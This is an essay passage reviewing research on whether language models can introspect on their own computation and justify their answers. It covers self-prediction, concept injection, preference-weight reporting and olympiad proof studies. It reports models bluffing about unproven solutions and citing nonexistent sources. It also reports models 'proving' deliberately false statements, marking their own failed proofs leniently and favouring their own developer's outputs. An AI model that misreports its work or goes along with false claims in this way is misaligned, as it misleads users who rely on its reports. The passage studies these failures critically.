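Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by self-simulation. It works out internally what it would write and then picks out the feature it was asked about. Similarly, a pupil asked for the last digit of the answer she would give to 36 + 59 could do the sum and say "5" without knowing how she adds. Self-simulation would also explain why the models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a review is too long to work out in one internal step.

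Llama's advantage also disappeared on a question that matters to the doctor, which is whether Llama would give in to a hint or to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well only because nothing resembles it more closely. To test for this, they compared models with near-twins, including versions of one model that had started training from different random numbers. They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model's real preference between two sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, is

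ln P(*S*₁) − ln P(*S*₂)

where P is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated judgements should match them better than they match a twin's.

Across 21 open models, they found no such effect, either for grammar or for predicting the next word. In the grammar test, the correlation between stated judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The models generally judged the sentences well, so misunderstanding the questions doesn't explain the low correlation. They seem to have used different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it.

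The models in this study weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models also did poorly before training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other settings or larger models might give a different result. But their objection applies to the feature descriptions, where an earlier version of Llama did as well as the copy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

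### Reporting what one cares about

Predicting an answer is less useful than saying what the answer depends on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested the second ability by giving GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini new preferences. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for things such as ceiling height and natural light. The character always prefers the option with the higher total:

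*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Here each *w* is a weight and each *x* is how much of that quality the option has. If the weights are 80 for light and −20 for floor area, and everything else is equal, Macbeth prefers a flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.5 for floor area (a total of 62) to one that scores 0.6 and 1.0 (a total of 28).

The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character but never the weights. They then worked out which weights the models were using from their new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to report these weights. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which lacked the new preferences. The heart disease experiments left open the explanation that a model can describe its reasons using general knowledge, which may suggest, for example, that blood pressure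 matters to a diagnosis. This result rules out that explanation, because general knowledge can't reveal that this Macbeth dislikes large flats.

When the researchers also trained GPT-4o to report the weights for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. Training on all 100 also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for new characters, where the model relied on its own ideas of what they would like rather than on preferences the researchers had given it. The best result the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

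This is good evidence that models can learn to report what influences their choices, but it isn't a test of privileged access. An observer could estimate the weights from the same list of choices, as the researchers did, and they didn't compare the models with such an observer. They don't claim that the models introspected. The training that taught GPT-4o to choose small flats for Macbeth may also have taught it to say that he likes them, in which case it didn't need to examine how it chose.

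### Inserting a thought

Lindsey, who also led the study of Claude's addition, tested for grounding by changing a model's internal activity and seeing whether its reports changed. To find a pattern for the concept "all caps", for example, he recorded Claude's activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. This gave a list of numbers, *v*. In a new conversation, he told Claude that he might insert a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials he added the pattern to the activity *h* in one layer, so that it became

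*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength.

In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time.

The wording of the question affects what the answer shows. If someone inserts the concept of love into a model and asks what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" just because the insertion makes that word more likely. That requires no knowledge of its own state. But a model that answers "yes" when asked whether it notices an unusual thought, and "no" when there isn't one, must somehow register that something is unusual. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence, not proof, that the model represents its own state.

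A success rate of 20% would mean little if the model also claimed to notice thoughts that weren't there. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models and measured false alarms. For Gemma3-27B, the results were:

| Version of the model | Reports a thought when there is one | Reports a thought when there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
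| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| The same, with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version was no better than guessing. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after training on example answers alone. The last row suggests that ordinary training can also hide the ability. The researchers think that when a model learns to refuse requests, it also learns to deny having thoughts. Removing this tendency made Gemma detect far more insertions, but it both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials.

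They also traced how detection works. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the model. Some concepts were much easier to detect than others. Of 500 concepts, the model detected 242 at least 32% of the time. The quality that best distinguished these from the rest was correlated (0.61) with how easily a concept can be put into words. If this holds more generally, "bread" may be easier for a model to report than "a sum somewhere near 92".

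A grounded report can still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude reply "bread" where the word made no sense, and Claude said it was an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into Claude's activity from before the reply, Claude accepted that it had intended the word. Its claim depended on its earlier activity, as a grounded report should, but Claude had not chosen the word in either case.

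These experiments provide little evidence about whether Claude could report how it adds. An inserted thought is a disturbance, and the circuit in Gemma detects disturbances. When Claude adds 36 and 59 normally, there is no disturbance to detect. Lindsey warns that the setting is unnatural, that Claude still fails most of the time, and that it may invent further details even when it names the right concept.

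### Who checks the teacher?

A model that learns from an interpretability tool may also learn the tool's mistakes. One feature in Llama responds to phrases such as "rather than", but the catalogue labels it as technical terms about computation. The trained explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, and received no credit because its description didn't match the label. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions with a score of zero, they attributed only about 27 of the scores to the explainer's mistakes and more than 40 to poor labels.

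The explainer can do better than its teacher in such cases because one wrong label has little effect among thousands of others, but it can't correct a mistake that all the labels share. If Claude carries digits in the part of its computation that the attribution graphs miss, a model trained on the graphs would learn to report that it doesn't, and would get a perfect score when tested against them.

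Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a simpler tool. Their models classified short texts, for example as positive or negative. To find the most influential word, they hid each word *w* of a text *x* in turn and measured how much less probable the model's answer *y* became:

influence of *w* = P(*y* | *x*) − P(*y* | *x* without *w*)

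If hiding "hate" in "I hate waking up early" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, its influence is 0.55. The researchers turned the most influential words into three types of explanation. The model could name the word, rewrite the text with the word hidden, or replace the word to reverse its answer. An explanation passed if making the change reversed the answer.

After training, the larger of their two models passed more often on the sentiment task with all three types of explanation. Its pass rate rose from 14.0% to 25.5% when it named a word, and from 30.3% to 59.5% when it replaced one. A model trained on one type often improved on the others too, even though naming a word that supports an answer looks very different from writing a text that reverses it. Transfer to new subjects was weaker. Learning to name words for sentiment raised the pass rate by 7.2 percentage points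 on a logic task and 4.4 on news topics, but the other two types transferred poorly. On the logic task itself, training the larger model to replace words lowered its pass rate from 24.3% to 19.2%.

Doi and colleagues call their training explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has a set of explanations known to be completely faithful. In a sample for the larger model, only 30.4% of the training explanations that named a word passed the test, compared with 13.4% of the model's own. The figure is low partly because hiding one word often isn't enough to reverse an answer that depends on several.

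Reports from a trained model take less work to get than the same findings from a tool, and they come in ordinary language that a doctor can read. Plunkett and colleagues also hope that a model trained where researchers can check its reports will be accurate where they can't. Their result with untaught preferences supports this, but it still concerned choices between two options. Binder and colleagues found no consistent improvement on most other tests of self-knowledge. Qwen's success with hints doesn't show that it would mention a consultant's opinion, because all the hints had the same wording. For now, someone still has to check the reports from outside in each new setting, at least when a mistake would be serious.

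### A true report may give no reason

Even an accurate report may not justify the answer, as with the faulty adder that printed "carry line open". The doctor's model might learn to report, truthfully, "I called this patient high risk because the consultant did, and I would otherwise have said low." That would help the doctor by showing that the model had added nothing to the consultant's opinion, but it would give her no medical evidence for the answer. A true report can also weaken the case for an answer, for example by revealing that the model followed a planted hint.

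*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* suggests that developers could also train a model's behaviour to match its explanations. Instead of teaching Claude to report an estimate near 92, they could teach it to carry the one, as it already claims to do. Its account would then be true, and the steps it described would show that 95 is right. The researchers haven't tried this. It would work only if the explanation described a sound method, and a tool that traces mechanisms can't establish that.

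## Can language models justify their answers and take correction?

If a model truthfully tells a doctor that it followed a consultant's opinion, it has explained its answer but hasn't given the doctor a medical reason to accept it. To find out whether a model can justify its answers, someone has to examine its reasons and then challenge them. A teacher does this when she reads a pupil's column working for the answer 95, objects to a step, and sees whether the pupil defends it or gives it up. She could examine a language model in the same way.

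Mathematics is a good subject for examining whether language models can justify their answers, because a proof sets out all the grounds for a result. An expert can check each step without trusting whoever wrote it.

### Right answers with unsound steps

Suppose a problem asks for the largest number *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive numbers *a* and *b*. If both numbers are 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is *C*, so *C* can't be more than 2. The numbers 1 and 4 only require that *C* be at most 2.5. After a few more pairs, 2 looks like a good guess, and it is the right answer. But trying pairs can't justify it, since there are infinitely many. A proof starts from the fact that a square is never negative:

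(√*a* − √*b*)² ≥ 0, so *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) ≥ 0, so *a* + *b* ≥ 2√(*ab*)

This covers every pair at once, and the case where both numbers are 1 shows that nothing larger than 2 will do.

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested 29 models on 200 much harder inequality problems and told them to use clear, rigorous steps. One language model judged the final answer. Four more judges each looked for one kind of fault: a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, a missing step, a rounded number where the proof needed an exact one, or an arithmetic error. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five judges.

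| Model | Right final answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| Average of all models | 43.0% | 5.0% |

On average, the judges found a missing step in 85% of a model's solutions and a conclusion drawn from examples in about 60%. They found arithmetic errors in only 7%, so the models were much better at calculating than at justifying their answers.

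The judges also made mistakes. On solutions that people had marked, the judge for missing steps agreed with the human markers 96% of the time, but the judge for arithmetic agreed only 71%. The arithmetic judge rarely failed a solution, so its mistakes can't explain the gap between the two columns. A length limit explains some of the gap for o3, which reached about 31% when it could write more, but the limit made no difference to o1.

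In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used human judges instead. They tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high school contest that requires full proofs. They ran the first tests within hours of the problems' release in March and added newer models later. Each of the eleven models tried every problem four times, and two experts marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum total of 42. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6. Seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions received full marks.

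The models almost always claimed to have found a solution, whereas human contestants who fail usually know that they haven't. The exceptions were two attempts at the second problem in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Other models called essential steps trivial and skipped them. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited sources that didn't exist, which in Brandom's terms is claiming an entitlement that nobody has.

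### From bluff to proof

These results were soon out of date. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's account of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs in ordinary language. In Google's announcement, quoted in Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the olympiad's president said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow".

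The improvement may have been less sudden than it looks from the scores. In Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO*, the author recalls thinking in the spring that models such as o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of these problems. On this view, the later models combined abilities that earlier ones already had.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA olympiad. Language models marked the proofs first, and then people reviewed every solution. Six problems are too few to rank models reliably, but the scores show that some models can now write full proofs for new and difficult problems. The researchers also submitted a set of machine-written solutions to the official jury of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, a contest for undergraduates, without revealing where they came from.

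In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced that their AI models had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One was Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*), and the other was Huawei. Both scores are the companies' own claims, though Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the organisers marked both sets of solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to Antena 3's *AI a rezolvat perfect problemele de la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică*. An investor, Deedy Das, reported perfect scores for four models from other companies, but the evidence for these is weaker. Jurnalul notes that he ran the test himself and that AI agents based on Claude did the marking.

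A model that writes a correct proof has justified its answer, no matter how it found the proof. The contest problems were new, so the models also passed another of the teacher's tests by applying what they had learned to new problems.

### Proving what is false

If a teacher asks a pupil to prove that 36 + 59 is 85, the pupil should refuse, because the sum is 95. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a similar test for research mathematics. The researchers took statements from the summaries of recent papers, made them false, for example by reversing an implication, and asked models to prove the false versions. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it couldn't find a proof, and failed if it claimed to have proved it.

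| Model | Score for proofs, 2026 USA olympiad | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 got a nearly perfect score on the olympiad but claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. The companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

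These statements come from research and are much harder to judge than a school sum, which would excuse a model for failing to notice that one was false. It doesn't excuse claiming a proof, because the model could have passed by saying it couldn't prove the statement. The wording of the request is a better excuse. In textbooks and exams, whatever follows "prove that" is nearly always true, and a pupil who had only seen such questions might also assume that a proof existed and bend her argument to reach the conclusion. But people ask for a proof to find out whether a claim is true, and a reader who can't check the proof herself learns little from it if its author would have written something similar for a false claim.

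Someone who can't check a proof themselves could ask for one in a formal language and run it through a proof checker. But in spring 2026, even GPT-5.5 produced such a proof for only 7 of the 41 research statements in another of the platform's tests. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that formal proofs can run to thousands of lines.

### Marking one's own work

To test whether models can recognise mistakes, researchers have had them mark proofs, including their own. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. *Beyond Benchmarks* used three newer models as markers for the 2026 contest. The table compares the marks each model gave its own proofs with the marks people settled on, both as percentages of full marks.

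| Model marking its own proofs | Contest | Human mark | Its own mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2025 | 2% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 | 2025 | 4% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 2025 | 19% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 47% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 95% | 96% |

In 2025, o3-mini gave its own failed proofs nearly half marks, even though it had been given the correct solution. It graded other models' proofs just as leniently, so it wasn't simply favouring its own. But o4-mini did show a bias, giving solutions by OpenAI's models 41.3% more points than others after adjusting for the marks human graders gave.

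GPT-5.4 had few mistakes of its own to find, so its last row is weak evidence. Its marks for the other two models are stronger evidence because they matched the human marks exactly, at 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The human reviewers worked after the models had marked the proofs, so the earlier marks may have influenced them, but the reviewers still disagreed sharply with the other two models' marks.

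It is easier to recognise a bad proof than to repair it. Sheng and colleagues had models criticise and revise their own solutions to 40 of the inequality problems. After one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for sound solutions rose from 43% to 48%, a gain of about two problems. The researchers call self-criticism promising, but such a small gain doesn't show that the model can reliably find its own errors.

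A model can correct itself more easily when its surroundings show that it has gone wrong. Anthropic describes an attempt by Claude Opus 5 at a puzzle game without instructions, where the model had to work out the rules by playing. According to a language model that reviewed the record, Claude pursued elaborate, untested theories on one level before abruptly correcting itself, and its failures improved its later play. This is a single game, judged by another model. Noticing a mistake in the game is also easier than finding a gap in a proof, because the game shows whether a move has worked, and a written proof gives no such feedback when it skips a step.

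### When somebody objects

The teacher's next test is to object to the pupil's answers, the right ones as well as the wrong ones. When an experimenter does this to a model, let *w* be the share of wrong answers that a model withdraws after an objection, and *r* the share of right answers that it withdraws. What matters is the difference:

*w* − *r*

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 sums right and, when someone objects to an answer, withdraws it half the time. It withdraws 10 of its 20 wrong answers and 40 of its 80 right ones, so *w* and *r* are both 0.5 and the difference is zero. The objections did not help it tell wrong answers from right ones, although withdrawing 10 mistakes may look like openness to correction. A careful experimenter would also compare objections that include a reason with objections that only assert the answer is wrong, since a good reason should raise *w* and leave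 *r* unchanged.

The contests don't test this. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists follow-up questions and feedback from users among the things its platform leaves out. The experiments with planted cues come closer, but in Young's study, for example, the professor's opinion came with the question, before the model had given an answer. The false statements test a similar weakness, since the model again goes along with a user's untrue claim. Neither result shows how often a model would abandon a proof it had already given.

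Even if a model withdraws a mistake, the correction may not last. When a user points out a missing carry, the objection becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words, so it can affect the rest of the conversation. But the model's internal numbers don't change, so the model may omit the carry again in a new conversation, where the objection is gone. Some products save notes and add them to the text of later conversations.

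To correct the model itself, its developers have to train it further. Petrov and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1 made noticeably more algebra slips than other models. The May 2025 version made no critical calculation mistakes, and its score rose from 2.0 to 12.6. Everyone who uses the new version gets the correction, whereas correcting a pupil changes only that pupil.

Such training can also teach the wrong lesson. Developers often reward a model for its final answer, which they tell it to put in a box so that a program can find it. Many models then boxed answers to problems that asked for a proof. One problem in the 2025 contest concerned Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it. It asked for every power *k* such that raising the numbers in a row to the power *k* always gives a whole-number average, whichever row you choose. The row 1, 2, 1 rules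 out *k* = 1, because the average is 4/3, but squaring gives 1, 4, 1, with an average of 2. The full answer is every even *k*. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed only the number 2. It failed another of the teacher's tests, which is to accept what follows from your own reasoning. Petrov and colleagues blame the habit of looking for a single answer to box.

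### Could it teach someone else?

A pupil who can teach a classmate to carry has to explain the method clearly and notice when he gets it wrong. The human judges of the 2026 contest consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than other models', because it divided them into sections and stated intermediate results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tended to explain each step. Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details, and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to follow.

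These judges already knew how to read a proof, though, and a learner may not. In a talk summarised in the University of Bergen's *Wittgenstein and Practice*, the philosopher Kim-Erik Berts argues that pupils who meet proofs for the first time are learning a new way of checking a claim. They may not yet recognise what is on the page as a proof, let alone understand it. Berts adds that a proof can play different roles, depending on why someone presents it. A teacher who shows a class why two odd numbers add up to an even one may want to convince them of it, or to introduce them to proof using something they already believe. If a model gives the same polished argument in both situations, it might satisfy an expert, but the class might not be able to follow it.

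GPT-5.4's accurate marking suggests that some models can do the other half of a teacher's job, noticing mistakes. But pointing out a mistake doesn't ensure that the pupil learns from it. In Wittgenstein's example, the pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 agreed with everything his teacher pointed out and still went on in his own way. To find out whether learners benefit from a model's explanations, researchers would have to teach comparable groups with and without them, then test everyone later without the model. A pupil who does well only while the model is available may just have copied its answers.

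### Has a trained model joined the practice?

Even if a model could do all of this well, someone could still ask whether it takes part in the practice of giving reasons or only produces text that people use when they give reasons. One answer is that training brings a model into the practice much as lessons bring in a child. Supporters of this answer can cite Wittgenstein's chimpanzee, which follows a rule only because another chimpanzee has taught it, and Turing's hope of educating networks.

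Recent proofs support this view better than the models of early 2025 did. A critic could say then that developers had rewarded right answers and got them, often with worthless arguments. Models have since learned to give sound arguments too. The critic can reply that a child who hears "no" learns that 1004 is wrong, whereas training only makes some text less likely. But one could describe the child's brain in similar terms. Wittgenstein looked at what a pupil goes on to do, and by that test models' willingness to prove false statements is the more serious problem. Floyd stresses in her summary for the Bergen workshop that people who share a practice also dispute how to go on. A model that will prove whatever anyone asks takes no part in such disputes. GPT-5.5's much higher score suggests that training can improve this as well. The failure therefore counts against particular models more than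 against the idea of training them into the practice.

Mark Risjord, who also spoke at the University of Bergen workshop, discusses another difficulty. Wittgenstein and Brandom hold that the ability to represent things depends on social interaction, but even simple cooperation seems to require each party to know what the other knows and intends, and so to be able to represent things already. If so, nobody could first acquire the ability by interacting with others. This objection would apply to children as much as to machines, and Risjord answers it by proposing a less demanding account of what acting together requires. The less such an account requires, the more easily a model could count as acting together with its users.

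The opposite view is that a model makes no commitments in Brandom's sense, and that people are responsible for its output. When OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts, for example, the model that wrote them had no reputation to lose and could not have withdrawn them itself. If a model gives a shopkeeper 500 as the answer to 25 × 20 on Monday and 480 in a new conversation on Tuesday, she can complain to the company, but it makes little sense to accuse the model of breaking its word.

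In *From Calculus to Language Game*, Durt urges caution for a related reason. He argues that a computer transforms states without understanding what they represent, and that its users supply the interpretation and then mistakenly credit the machine with it. He takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a novel-writing machine, which need not understand the dots of ink it prints, though there would be no novel unless somebody could. One could say the same of a proof. This shows that a practice needs readers who understand, but not that a machine could never be one of them. The division between a machine that writes and people who interpret is also harder to draw now that models mark proofs. GPT-5.4 distinguished good arguments from bad ones about as well as the human reviewers did. Someone who still denies that it understood them has to explain what else understanding a proof requires.

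The argument about commitments is less affected by this, because it concerns what people can hold a speaker to, not how well she reasons. Within a single conversation, though, a user can track the model's commitments, much as Brandom describes. She can remind the model that it said 500, ask it to reconcile this with 480, and expect it to withdraw one of them. Someone who kept her word only until the end of each conversation would be a poor business partner, but she could still discuss arithmetic.

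This suggests that a model can take part in some of the practice without taking part in all of it. Durt asks how far technology can go beyond processing symbols, and says this isn't a yes-or-no question. He distinguishes rigid from creative rule-following. Creative rule-following requires a kind of understanding that the rigid kind does not, and draws on the body, the mind and culture together. A machine would have to replicate or simulate creative rule-following to take a full part in open-ended conversation, which Durt thinks is an enormous challenge.

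Durt also doubts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of rules. He thinks such a book probably belongs in fairy tales. Language models make it seem more plausible, since a person could in principle carry out a model's calculations on paper, given an enormous amount of time. The model's conversation isn't perfect, and Searle's question about understanding remains open, but we can no longer safely assume that keeping up a conversation about a proof requires understanding the way people do.

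Adding is a fairly rigid activity, but finding a proof for a new olympiad problem isn't, because contestants have no rule for what to try. The contest results are therefore stronger evidence than a long list of correct sums. They don't show that models can do everything Durt has in mind, since ordinary conversation leaves much more unsaid than a proof does.

Oskari Kuusela, another speaker at the workshop, thinks that saying rule-following depends on a community's agreement is empty as an explanation. He thinks such remarks are better taken as descriptions of what people do when they follow rules. If he is right, taking part in a practice isn't a hidden property that a model either has or lacks. Someone who has described what a model can prove, what it wrongly claims to prove, how it responds to objections and who answers for its mistakes may have nothing further to discover, even if she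 still hesitates over what to call it. A pupil who wrote excellent proofs but also "proved" most of the false statements put to her would puzzle any teacher, and ordinary talk about pupils gives little guidance on how to describe her.
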